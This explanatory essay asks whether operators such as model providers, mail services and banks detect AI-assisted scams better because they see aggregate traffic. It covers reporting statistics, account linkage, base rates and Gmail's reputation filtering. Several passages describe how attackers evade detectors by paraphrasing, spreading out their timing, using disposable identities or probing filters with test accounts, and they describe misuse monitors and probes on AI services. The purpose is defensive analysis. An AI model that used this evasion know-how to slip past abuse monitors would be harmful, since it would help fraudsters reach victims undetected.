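# Do Platform Operators Gain an Advantage over AI-Enabled Abuse by Seeing All the Traffic?

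## What platform operators see and why it might favour defenders

Companies that run email, payment, social media and AI services see the activity of millions of customers, and they search it for spammers, fraudsters and hackers. An attacker sees only their own accounts and the responses those accounts get. Defenders have long relied on this difference. The work of stopping people from using online services to harm others is called trust and safety, and an open question in the field is whether the difference still favours defenders when an AI model can write an attacker's messages, help build their website and carry on their conversations.

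An operator is an organisation whose service handles many parties' activity, such as a mailbox provider, a card network or an AI company. Aggregate visibility is an operator's ability to observe and compare activity across all its users. The optimistic claim is that this visibility gives operators a lasting advantage over people who abuse their services.

### One scam and the companies it passed through

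OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, which the company named Date Bait, that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for an invented dating and escort service, then paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, human workers and automated software kept up the romance and steered the men to fake dating websites. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete "tasks" that required increasingly large payments by bank transfer or digital wallet. When a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him.

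OpenAI was the model provider in this scheme. A model provider runs an AI model on its own servers and gives customers access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests directly. Each API request carries an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. The Date Bait group included a cluster of ordinary ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

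OpenAI could see a great deal of the group's activity, but not the money it took. Supervisors and workers used ChatGPT to translate for each other and to produce daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to take in the final extraction. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The scammers' inputs suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. OpenAI also acknowledged that it lacked full visibility into how and where the scammers in an earlier romance scam had used the messages they generated.

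OpenAI published only its own evidence. The other rows below give what companies of each kind ordinarily hold.

| Operator | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, replies, accounts and API use | Whether anyone sent the message or paid |
| Advertising platform | The advert, its intended audience, the advertiser's account | The conversation on Telegram |
| Messaging service | Accounts, timing and volume of messages, users' complaints; the text too, unless encryption hides it | Who or what drafted the text; the bank transfer |
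| Domain registrar or web host | Registration details, the site's address, its traffic or files | What the scammers told visitors beforehand |
| Bank or digital wallet | Payer, recipient, amount, the history of its own customers' accounts | The romance that led to the payment |

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that "no single defender sees the whole of a scam". Sometimes one operator has to tell another where to look. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a different Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp.

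The scammers saw their whole scam, from first advert to last payment, but much less of the operators. They could tell whether the model answered or refused, whether an advert ran, whether an account still worked and whether a payment cleared. They could not tell which detail had raised suspicion, how close an account was to a ban, or how their behaviour compared with that of ordinary customers. The defender's information advantage is therefore only partial, because an operator sees one stage of many campaigns while an attacker sees every stage of their own.

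### Content and metadata

What an operator can learn depends partly on whether it reads what people write. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) defines content as the information in a message or file, and metadata as information about a message, file or user. For a Telegram message, the words are content, while the sender, the time, the network address and the number of messages sent that hour are metadata. The boundary depends on context. A photograph is content when it is in the body of a message but metadata when it is a user's profile picture.

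An operator can detect some abuse from metadata alone. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them, but WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes what the company can still see. When an account registers, WhatsApp has its phone number, mobile carrier and internet address, and can check whether known abusers recently used the same network. It can later measure how fast the account sends messages. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive, whatever the messages contain. The "typing" notice in a chat is also a clue, since a crude spamming program may send text without triggering it.

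Model providers are in a different position, because prompts and replies pass through their servers in readable form. Even so, the text often doesn't show whether a request is abusive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Much of Date Bait's use of ChatGPT fell into this zone. For example, a request to translate a supervisor's message to an employee looks the same whether the employee works for an insurance company or a scam targeting lonely men.

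AI also makes the wording of messages less useful as evidence of abuse, relative to behaviour and technical traces. Clumsy grammar and repeated wording used to give scams away, and a language model removes both at almost no cost. It does not by itself supply a fresh phone number or a bank account with a plausible history. Meta argues that detection based on behaviour and technical traces works however convincing the generated content becomes. Meta is describing its own defences, and attackers can disguise metadata too. But disguising it usually means buying or renting something, which leaves defenders better placed than if they had to judge messages by their prose style.

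### Why seeing everyone might help

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla described the software that checked every action on Facebook for abuse. They said its two advantages over attackers were global knowledge and user feedback.

Global knowledge is close to what aggregate visibility means. An operator that observes everyone has a picture of normal behaviour, and can pick out accounts that depart from it or that resemble one another too closely. Suppose a model provider receives one request to translate a flirtatious message into Indonesian. Nothing follows from it. Now suppose thirty accounts send such requests from the same network, in shifts, each on behalf of several different "girlfriends". That looks like a workplace. Establishing that separate messages, payments, accounts or requests come from the same actor or campaign is called linkage, and it requires a view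 of all thirty accounts. (How far such a comparison can be trusted depends on how rare abuse is and how often innocent people happen to behave alike.)

User feedback lets an operator learn from one victim and protect other users. It can be explicit, such as marking a message as spam, or implicit, such as deleting a post or rejecting a friend request. WhatsApp says its engineers label the worst offenders, train a statistical model on how those accounts behaved, and apply the model to new accounts. If the earlier accounts had sent 50 messages before a ban, similar ones should now be banned sooner, some before they send anything. Groups can file false reports to silence someone, so WhatsApp gives more weight to a complaint about a first message from an unknown number. Even so, the providers that Pfefferkorn surveyed rated user reports the most useful means of detecting most kinds of abuse. The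 survey was small, but its respondents included some of the largest messaging services.

The operator can also change its rules without announcing them. Stein and colleagues describe the contest as a cycle with four phases: the attacker attacks, the defender detects the attack and prepares a response, the response takes effect, and the attacker notices and changes the attack. The attack does damage only during the first two phases, so the defender tries to shorten those and lengthen the last two.

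Secrecy lengthens the third phase. Facebook could leave a suspected phishing message visible to the account that sent it and hide it from everyone else, so that the attacker kept believing it had arrived. Relying on clues that are hard to change lengthens the fourth phase. Facebook's engineers preferred clues such as network addresses to more easily changed ones such as wording. WhatsApp appears to follow the same reasoning. According to heise online's *WhatsApp fights spam*, it planned to limit the number of messages sent to people who do not reply, and did not specify the maximum.

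### Why it might not be enough

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops with 43 specialists, notes that creating one attack that works is easier than protecting against every possible attack, an imbalance that long predates AI. Seeing all the traffic does not remove this imbalance, because an operator may stop almost every attack and still be harmed by those that get through.

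The argument that attackers need only a few successes is strong for careful, targeted attacks and much weaker for bulk fraud. An intruder who wants one company's files needs to succeed only once and may leave very few traces for anyone to compare. A scam compound has to pay wages and needs a steady supply of victims, so it has to repeat itself, and an operator with a wide view is good at spotting repetition. AI reduces this difference somewhat because it lets one person tailor messages to thousands of targets. If a new message shares nothing with earlier ones, what the operator learned from previous victims is less helpful, and it has to rely on whatever the attacker still reuses.

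Attackers can also discover secret rules by opening test accounts, varying one detail at a time and noting what gets through. Stein and colleagues call these accounts canaries and say that a defender must actively mislead the attackers who run them. This deception has limits, because legitimate customers blocked by mistake need to find out and appeal, and anything the operator tells them may also inform an attacker.

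Finally, attackers can leave a platform. A scammer banned from one messaging service can try another, and a user banned by one model provider can open an account with a competitor. Attackers can also avoid model providers by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No provider then sees the prompts. The 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls providers' logs the clearest and most detailed source on how attackers use AI, but warns that they miss self-hosted models completely and show only fragments when an attacker splits the work among several providers.

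Specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and the answer varies with the kind of abuse. The anti-scam experts whom Kelley and colleagues consulted expected AI to cut costs on both sides and preserve an uneasy balance, while the election specialists thought attackers were already ahead. Meta says defenders have a structural advantage that is "real but not permanent". Its reason is that attackers still need real-world infrastructure, institutional knowledge and coordination among people, which AI cannot yet replicate for them. If the advantage comes mainly from those needs rather than from what operators can see, more capable AI agents could erode it even if operators saw as much as before.

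### Four meanings of "advantage"

Some of this disagreement exists because "advantage" can mean at least four things, and an operator can have one without the others.

The most modest advantage is detection, where the operator finds abuse that someone with a narrower view would miss. OpenAI did this when it found the Date Bait accounts. But a list of campaigns found is weak evidence of a general ability to detect abuse, because it leaves out the campaigns that were missed.

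Acting in time is harder. OpenAI estimated that Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, so the ban came too late for many of them. A faster response can be better even if it is less accurate. Stein and colleagues prefer a filter that wrongly flags 2% of cases today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to one that wrongly flags 1% tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000.

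A third meaning concerns the attacker's costs after displacement, the movement of abuse to another service, tool or method after one is closed to it. A simple inequality shows what the operator is trying to do. An account is worth running as long as

*m × r × v > c*

where *m* is the number of messages it sends before a ban, *r* the share of recipients who pay, *v* the average payment, and *c* the cost of obtaining and running the account. Take invented figures: the account costs $2, and one recipient in 10,000 pays $100. Each message then earns a cent on average, and the account must send 200 messages to break even. A ban after 50 makes it a loss. But if AI halves the running cost and doubles the response rate, the account breaks even at 50 messages, and the operator has to act faster just to stay where it was.

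The scammer can also move to a rival service that bans accounts more slowly. The ban then costs the scammer the price of the move plus any income lost by working there, which may be large or close to nothing. Meta concedes that disruption usually displaces threats and rarely eliminates them, and claims only that it makes them more expensive.

The last and most demanding meaning is a reduction in total harm across all services and victims, including harm to wrongly blocked customers. An operator can pass the first three tests and fail this one if the scammers it drives out find as many victims elsewhere. This test is also the hardest to settle from an operator's own records. OpenAI could count the accounts it banned in Date Bait, but it could not confirm what the victims had lost. OpenAI also says the full scale of the losses caused by the Cambodian network, which it traced from WhatsApp's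 lead, is unknown.

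## How pooling traffic makes abuse easier to detect

Most people who receive a scam message delete it and tell nobody. An operator learns of a campaign from the few who complain, and a large operator hears from more of them than a small one does.

Suppose a campaign consists of *N* events, such as messages, payments or requests to an AI model. An operator carries a share *s* of them, and the people affected report each one with probability *p*. On average the operator receives

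*s × N × p*

reports. Take a campaign of 100,000 scam emails, of which recipients report one in a thousand. A mailbox provider with 30% of the traffic handles 30,000 of the emails and can expect 30 reports. A company with one hundred-thousandth of the traffic gets a single email and can expect 0.001 reports. On average, a thousand such campaigns would have to reach the company before its staff complained about one.

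Now suppose that an operator starts an investigation after five reports. If recipients decide independently whether to complain, the number of reports closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. Writing λ for the expected number, the chance of exactly *k* reports is

*P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!*

and the chance of at least five is one minus the sum of *P(0)* to *P(4)*.

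| Share of traffic | Expected reports | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | Near certain (falls short about 4 times in a billion) |
| 10% | 10 | 97% |
| 5% | 5 | 56% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.001 | About 8 in a billion billion |

The last figure is too high, since a single email can't draw five reports. Increasing a provider's share from 1% to 10% makes it far more likely to notice the campaign. Above 10%, a larger share adds little to that likelihood, but the provider notices the campaign sooner. The provider with 30% gets its fifth report, on average, when the scammer has sent about 17,000 of the 100,000 emails, compared with 50,000 for a provider with 10%.

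One report per thousand is an invented rate, and real rates can be far higher. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a large company whose employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails. It estimates that a campaign aimed at 100 employees would draw between 8 and 25 reports, one of them probably within five minutes. Such a company can detect the campaign by itself. The large operator's advantage is greatest when the attacker sends only a few messages to each company and each recipient is unlikely to report them.

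A few complaints don't prove abuse, either. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. At one report per thousand messages, the invented scam looks much like a legitimate shop whose newsletter annoys a few recipients. The reports give the operator a reason to investigate, but it needs other evidence to decide whether the sender is abusive.

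### Linkage

So far the large provider has known that all 30 reports concern one campaign. Suppose instead that the scammer splits the 100,000 emails into 1,000 batches of 100, with nothing connecting the batches. The provider still handles 30,000 emails and gets about 30 reports, but it now expects only 0.03 reports per batch. The chance that any of the 1,000 batches reaches five reports is about one in five million. To the provider, the 30 reports seem to concern about 30 unrelated senders. It could investigate after a single report, but then it would have to investigate nearly every honest sender too.

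Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, isolated this effect with historical Amazon reviews. They added manipulated reviews and measured how far each product's ratings departed from normal, without looking at who had posted. They then scored each account by adding up the distortions it had taken part in. They kept the manipulated reviews fixed and varied only how often the same accounts reappeared, which changed how much of the attack they could attribute to the same accounts. With the least reuse, a manipulating account scored higher than an ordinary one half the time, no better than chance. With the most reuse, it did so about 80% of the time.

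Linkage also lets an operator act on messages that nobody reported. In the last five months of the phishing experiment, the company's staff reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar emails and found 252 campaigns made up of 28,830 messages.

An operator can look for many kinds of shared trace, and AI makes some of them much cheaper to vary than others.

| Shared trace | What the operator compares | What it costs to vary with AI |
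|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording, structure, meaning | Almost nothing for wording; more for meaning, since the scam still has to make its offer |
| Timing | Bursts, shifts, simultaneous posts | Little, apart from delay |
| Web pages | Addresses, identical files, page layout | Little for a new page; a new domain costs money |
| Infrastructure | Network addresses, hosting, devices | The price of renting or stealing replacements |
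| Payment details | Cards, bank accounts, billing names | A new card or account, often in someone else's name |

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the signals in this table that are easiest to evade. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then inserted fictional campaigns written by a language model. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one. A detector of identical text scored 1 when the campaign channels copied and pasted, but between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel paraphrased. A detector of simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95 when channels posted within five minutes of each other, but about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. A detector of shared links worked perfectly until the campaign stopped including links.

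Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that an attacker can remove all of these traces without losing anything. That is reasonable for propaganda, which takes effect once someone reads it. It is less convincing for fraud, because a scammer who removes the link needs another way to bring the victim to a payment page.

Similarity of meaning was a more durable signal. A detector that matched posts by meaning, including between posts in English and Russian, scored 1 on every campaign in which each channel pushed its message four times a day.

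Traces that are harder for attackers to change can survive even when AI disguises the attack. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a phishing email whose attachment hid malicious code behind strings of business terms, very likely with a language model's help. Microsoft's filter still blocked the campaign, partly because the attachment led to a domain already linked to phishing and each email listed the same address as sender and recipient. Microsoft sells the filter and chose the example, so the example shows only that such traces can be enough.

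Model providers can make similar comparisons. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one innocuous prompt tens of thousands of times, asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped connect one group of accounts, while another group was harder to recognise because it mixed account types.

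Language models can help link accounts as well as hide the links between them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used what people had written on the forum Hacker News to match them to their LinkedIn profiles. When tuned so that 99% of its claimed matches were correct, the system found 45% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method. But these people had openly linked their two profiles before the researchers removed the identifying details, so they probably weren't trying to hide. A scammer who has a model rewrite every message would be harder to match.

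### The trade-off between volume and concealment

The formula for expected reports also gives a rough price for hiding. Suppose the scammer wants each sending identity to run no more than a 1% risk of drawing five reports. The Poisson distribution then allows about 1.28 expected reports per identity, so against a given operator the scammer needs about

*s × N × p / 1.28*

identities that the operator cannot connect. For the example campaign that is 24. If recipients reported one email in ten, a rate within the range at the company in the phishing experiment, it would be more than 2,300.

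Each of the twenty-four identities may need its own domain, network address, payment card and web page, because one shared item could let the operator reconnect the batches. New identities also lack the good reputation score that helps established senders reach the inbox. This score is a running estimate of how likely a sender is to be abusive. When a usable identity is expensive, the attacker has a reason to use it repeatedly, and the operator can detect that repetition. Guo and colleagues therefore say their method can't catch one-off attacks or free, disposable identities.

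Abusers can instead avoid detection by doing less. In the Telegram experiment, the quietest campaigns posted their message once a day per channel instead of four times, using vague claims with no distinctive names. At most one of the ten channels that the meaning-based detector ranked as most suspicious then belonged to the campaign. Cutting output by three-quarters to stay hidden may be worthwhile for an influence campaign with patient sponsors, but much less so for a scam compound that has to pay wages.

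Campaigns may become easier to hide if honest users also let AI write for them, because a campaign stands out by being more repetitive than the traffic around it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a second test in which language models wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Those channels scored about 40 times higher than real ones on the measure of similarity, and every detector failed. The simulated channels all used one model and reacted to the same news, so real traffic is unlikely to become that uniform, but AI could still make it more repetitive.

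### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if the base rate, the share of all activity that is abusive, is low. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million accounts belong to abusers, and a detector catches 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 990 abusers but also produce about 100,000 false positives, which are legitimate accounts wrongly flagged as abusive. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

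Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flag is correct:

*P(abuse | flag) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of abuse that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent activity that it flags. When *b* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are correct if the detector misses nothing, and about 58% are correct if it misses 30% of intrusions. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of even the perfect detector's alarms are correct, and people would soon stop responding to them.

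An operator that doubles its accounts will typically double both the abusers and the innocent people it might flag, so the proportion of abusers stays the same. Pooling therefore helps only if the additional traffic improves the detector or allows comparisons between accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that combines weak evidence of abuse from many accounts on a simulated AI service. It outperformed monitors that judge one conversation at a time, but its lead narrowed as they added more innocent traffic.

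A second, independent signal helps much more. Each signal an account trips multiplies the odds that it is abusive by *d / f*, which is 990 for the detector above. The table shows the results when the operator flags only accounts that trip two such detectors. In the last row, the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so a fifth of the innocent accounts flagged by one also trip the other.

| Evidence required | Abusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
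|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two independent signals | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two overlapping signals | 980 | 20,000 | 5% |

Independent signals are hard to find. A rule about shared network addresses and a rule about simultaneous log-ins may both flag the same university library. Signals of different kinds should overlap less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a separate classifier with a probe, a small program that reads an AI model's internal activity. The pair resisted attacks better than a group of separate classifiers that needed more computing power, when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

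Recent detectors also make enough errors for a second signal to be useful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful segments when allowed to flag up to 5% of benign sessions. A language model that read the text caught 72.7%. This is a large improvement in *d*, but 5% of 100 million accounts would be five million people. At that setting, the probe is useful for choosing what to examine next but far too unreliable to justify a ban.

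An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times instead of acting on every alarm. While the operator waits, the attacker can harm anyone they reach.

### Missing reports and attackers who test the filter

Operators train their filters on labels, which are verdicts on past activity such as "spam" or "not spam", but many labels are missing. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam* (2007) that many Gmail users rarely or never pressed the button for reporting spam. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a poorly designed training process could treat the unreported majority as good mail, and the filter would learn to let the spam through. A large operator has more labels than a small one, but it also has more unreported spam that can mislead its filter.

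Other labels arrive late. In the phishing experiment, about 10% of reports came within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If webmail users were equally prompt and the scammer sent all 100,000 emails at once, the provider with 30% of traffic would have about three reports after five minutes and nine to twelve after half an hour. It would pass the threshold of five only after many people had read the email. A bank may wait far longer for a customer to notice and dispute a payment. Taylor and colleagues noted that the source and content of a dedicated campaign can change every hour, so a label may describe a version the attacker has already abandoned.

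Hiding information from attackers who test the filter can also leave the operator with fewer labels from users. Google could have sorted each user's spam folder by how suspicious the messages were, which would have helped people find and correct mistakes. But it would also have helped spammers, who regularly checked whether their messages arrived, as Taylor and colleagues noted.

But testing also creates traffic. Brown and colleagues invited people to attack their monitor and found that participants reused variants of the same trick across accounts. The monitor flagged them more often as the related attempts accumulated. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to find a gap may therefore be detected while searching, if the operator can link the attempts.

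### Why rare harms gain least

If an attack is a single event, *N* is 1, and an operator with 30% of the traffic has a 30% chance of carrying it. A report afterwards comes too late to stop the attack, and records of other attacks help only if this one resembles them.

People argued about this limit long before language models, when governments proposed searching personal records to find terrorists. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, Schneier wrote that data mining works best with a well-defined profile, a reasonable number of attacks each year and false alarms that do little harm. Card fraud meets all three conditions. Stanford CIS (2006) noted that fraud models draw on hundreds of thousands of known examples. It also quoted Jonas and Harper's *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, a report for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, which found "no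 meaningful patterns" among terrorist attacks, which are few and very different from one another. The report recommended that agencies get better at combining the records they already hold about specific suspects, an approach that still uses pooled records but starts with a lead.

Whether an attack is rare depends on who observes it. A break-in at one company is a single event for the victim, but it may take thousands of requests to an AI model. The model provider can compare those requests if it can link them. A single request can also be explicit enough to reveal abuse without any comparison.

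### Predictions

If this account is right, operators should do best against abuse that is high in volume, repetitive and hard to spread across unconnected identities, such as bulk spam and the repeated use of stolen cards. Large operators should detect such campaigns earlier than small operators do. They should have little advantage against an attack on one carefully chosen victim, unless the attack takes many steps on their service or someone gives them a lead.

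AI-written text should weaken filters that rely on wording more than those that rely on infrastructure or payment details. If fresh, unconnected accounts became cheaper, both kinds of filter should work less well, even if the operator saw as much traffic as before. Two findings would count against the pooling explanation. If operators caught bespoke attacks as reliably as bulk ones, something other than pooling would have to explain their success. And if much more bulk abuse got through as soon as AI could reword it, while attackers kept reusing the same domains, cards and servers, then traces that are expensive to replace would matter less for detection than the explanation implies.

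## Email providers and spam

Bulk spam is a good first test of the pooling explanation because the largest mailbox providers receive mail for hundreds of millions of people, and Google's engineers published unusually frank accounts of Gmail's filter in 2006 and 2007. Much has changed since then, but Google still lists the same basic evidence for identifying spam: the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and what users do with it.

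### Checking who sent a message

Anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email, so a provider that wants to judge senders by their past behaviour has to establish who they are. It does this mainly with two techniques.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. The list goes in the domain name system, the public directory that computers use to find one another. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, reproduce the April 2011 record for ietf.org, the domain of an internet standards body. It lists six ranges of addresses and ends with "-all", an instruction to reject mail from anywhere else. A server that receives a message from an ietf.org address looks up this record and checks whether the sending machine is on the list. The check can fail when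 someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the message, and the receiving server verifies it with a matching public key from the domain's directory entry. The industry group MAAWG explains that DKIM, unlike SPF, does not depend on the path a message travels. A signature can therefore survive forwarding, as long as nobody alters the signed parts.

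Neither technique shows that a sender is honest. A spammer who buys a domain can publish an SPF record for it and sign every message. Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam, according to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary of Google's 2006 paper. Passing the check therefore less than doubled the odds that a message was legitimate. In 2011, Mori and colleagues found SPF records for 37% of the domains on a prominent blacklist, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some spammers had authorised every IP address on the internet, which would let any hijacked computer send mail in their name. Others listed servers belonging to well-known webmail companies, apparently to look respectable.

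Authentication is useful because it ties each message to a domain, and the provider can then keep a record of how that domain behaves.

### The reputation score

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described the record that Gmail kept. For each authenticated domain, Gmail counted how its filter had classified past messages and how often users had disagreed, either by reporting a delivered message as spam or by rescuing one from the spam folder. It turned these counts into a score from 0, for a domain that sends only spam, to 100, for one that sends none. A simple ratio that combines the same counts, without any weights Google may have applied, is

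*R = 100 × (A − S + U) / T*

Here *T* is the number of messages from the domain, *A* the number the filter accepted, *S* the number of accepted messages that users reported as spam, and *U* the number that users rescued.

Mail from a domain with a very low score went straight to the spam folder, mail from one with a high score went to the inbox, and a statistical filter classified the rest. Metro gives 5 and 80 as example cut-offs. The table applies them to three invented domains that each send 10,000 messages.

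| Sender | Accepted | Reported | Rescued | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 9,400 | 250 | 50 | 92 | Inbox |
| Pushy newsletter | 7,000 | 600 | 100 | 65 | Statistical filter decides |
| Pill seller | 300 | 200 | 10 | 1.1 | Spam folder |

Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's finding that real spam domains had scores clustered around zero, while legitimate domains clustered between 90 and 100. Much of the mail with scores in between came from legitimate bulk senders with poor habits. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to let its mail through automatically.

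The simple ratio counts unreported spam as good mail. If a spammer's 10,000 messages all fool the filter and one recipient in a hundred reports them, the spammer scores 99, which is higher than eBay's score. A provider therefore has to give a complaint far more weight than the lack of one, as Google now does by limiting bulk senders' complaint rates to 0.3%.

The provider must also decide how quickly a score should change. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, a proposal for organisations to share reputation scores, used a moving average:

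*new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × share of good mail in the latest period*

If criminals take over the server of a business that scores 95 and send only spam from it, an α of 0.9 leaves the score at 85.5 after one period, and it takes 28 periods to drop below 5. With an α of 0.5, the score drops to 47.5 after one period and below 5 after five. But a lower α also helps spammers who build a good reputation before attacking. A new domain that starts at zero and sends only harmless mail passes 80 after three periods when α is 0.5, and after 16 when it is 0.9. Singaraju and Kang wanted reputations to be slow to earn and quick to lose, which an operator could achieve by using a higher α for rises than for falls.

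Judging senders by reputation does not always require seeing a huge share of email traffic. Venkataraman, Sen and colleagues, in *Exploiting Network Structure for Proactive Spam Mitigation*, studied 166 days of mail to a company site with only about 700 mailboxes. The site received 27 million spam messages and 1.4 million legitimate ones. On any given day, fewer than 2% of the network addresses that sent mail there sent a real mix of both, so even a small organisation could learn which regular senders to trust.

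New senders are harder to judge by reputation. In a later dissertation on the RepuScore system, Singaraju found that many senders appeared on only one day, and that low-scoring senders lasted 17 days on average, compared with 62 for high-scoring ones. By the time a small company has any history for a spam domain, the spammer may have abandoned it. A provider with millions of mailboxes should receive complaints sooner, so its wider view is most useful in a domain's first hours or days.

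### Learning new campaigns

Taylor and colleagues report that Gmail used the score alongside fixed rules written by engineers, rules inferred by machine learning, and clustering. The learned rules combined features of logistic regression and decision trees. Logistic regression gives each clue, such as a phrase or a type of link, a weight, then adds the weights and converts the total into a probability of spam. Decision trees capture combinations of clues, so a bank's name and a newly registered domain can count for more together than separately. The system had to work in every language, including some in which word boundaries are hard for software to detect.

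Clustering links emails from the same campaign, so a provider can judge a few messages and apply the verdict to the rest. Cloudmark, a spam-filtering company, built its service on this idea. When users report a message, its software blocks matching messages for everyone else. The company says the service covers about 180 million people and aims to classify a new attack from the first few reports.

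When a filter blocks a whole campaign after a few reports, a few malicious users can get an honest business blocked by filing false ones. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor proposed giving each reporter a reputation too, so that the filter could act quickly on complaints from people who had been right before. A newcomer with a hundred fake accounts would then have little influence until those accounts had built some record of accurate reports.

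Large language models now do some of the reviewing. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a model trained on phishing, malware and spam that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses language models to find new wordings and a smaller, faster model to block them, without waiting for large numbers of complaints. This partly solves the shortage of labels, since the operator no longer needs a victim to report every new kind of message.

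Google also reported that users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. That is encouraging, but complaints could also fall if the scams that got through had become more convincing, because people don't report messages they believe.

### What went wrong at Google

Unreported spam could enter Gmail's training data as good mail, but Taylor and colleagues thought it was worse for legitimate mail to enter as spam. Users rarely looked in their spam folders, so they seldom corrected the filter when it hid a legitimate message. If engineers had treated every uncorrected message in the folder as confirmed spam, the filter would have learned to repeat its mistakes. Google used rules of thumb to choose training examples, along with methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

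Campaigns could change hourly, so Taylor and colleagues concluded that the filter had to update continuously and learn from relatively few examples. They also suggested filtering phishing more aggressively than advertising, because a missed advert only annoys the recipient.

Once email providers began to trust authenticated domains with good records, spammers wanted to send from those domains. They used software to open thousands of accounts at established webmail services, whose mail arrived authenticated and with a good reputation score. Other providers couldn't simply block these services' domains, because almost all the mail from them was legitimate.

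Webmail services tried to stop automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that only people could solve at the time. Spammers responded by sending the puzzles to paid workers and to people who solved them to reach another, often dubious, website, without knowing whom they were helping.

Visibility into email spam was split between the sending and receiving providers. The provider that hosted a spammer's account could see who had opened the account, but often didn't learn whether recipients had marked the messages as spam. Those complaints went to the receiving provider, which could not see the account's history. Taylor and colleagues noted that feedback from cooperative recipients and other services could help.

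### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

In February 2024 Gmail began requiring anyone who sent its users 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate those messages and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders had set up their systems badly, which let attackers hide among them. Gmail had earlier required only that all incoming mail have some form of authentication, and that rule had already reduced the number of unauthenticated messages users received by 75%.

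Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports Google's own figures on the effects of the new rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. In November 2025 Google began to reject more of the mail that broke the rules, some of it permanently.

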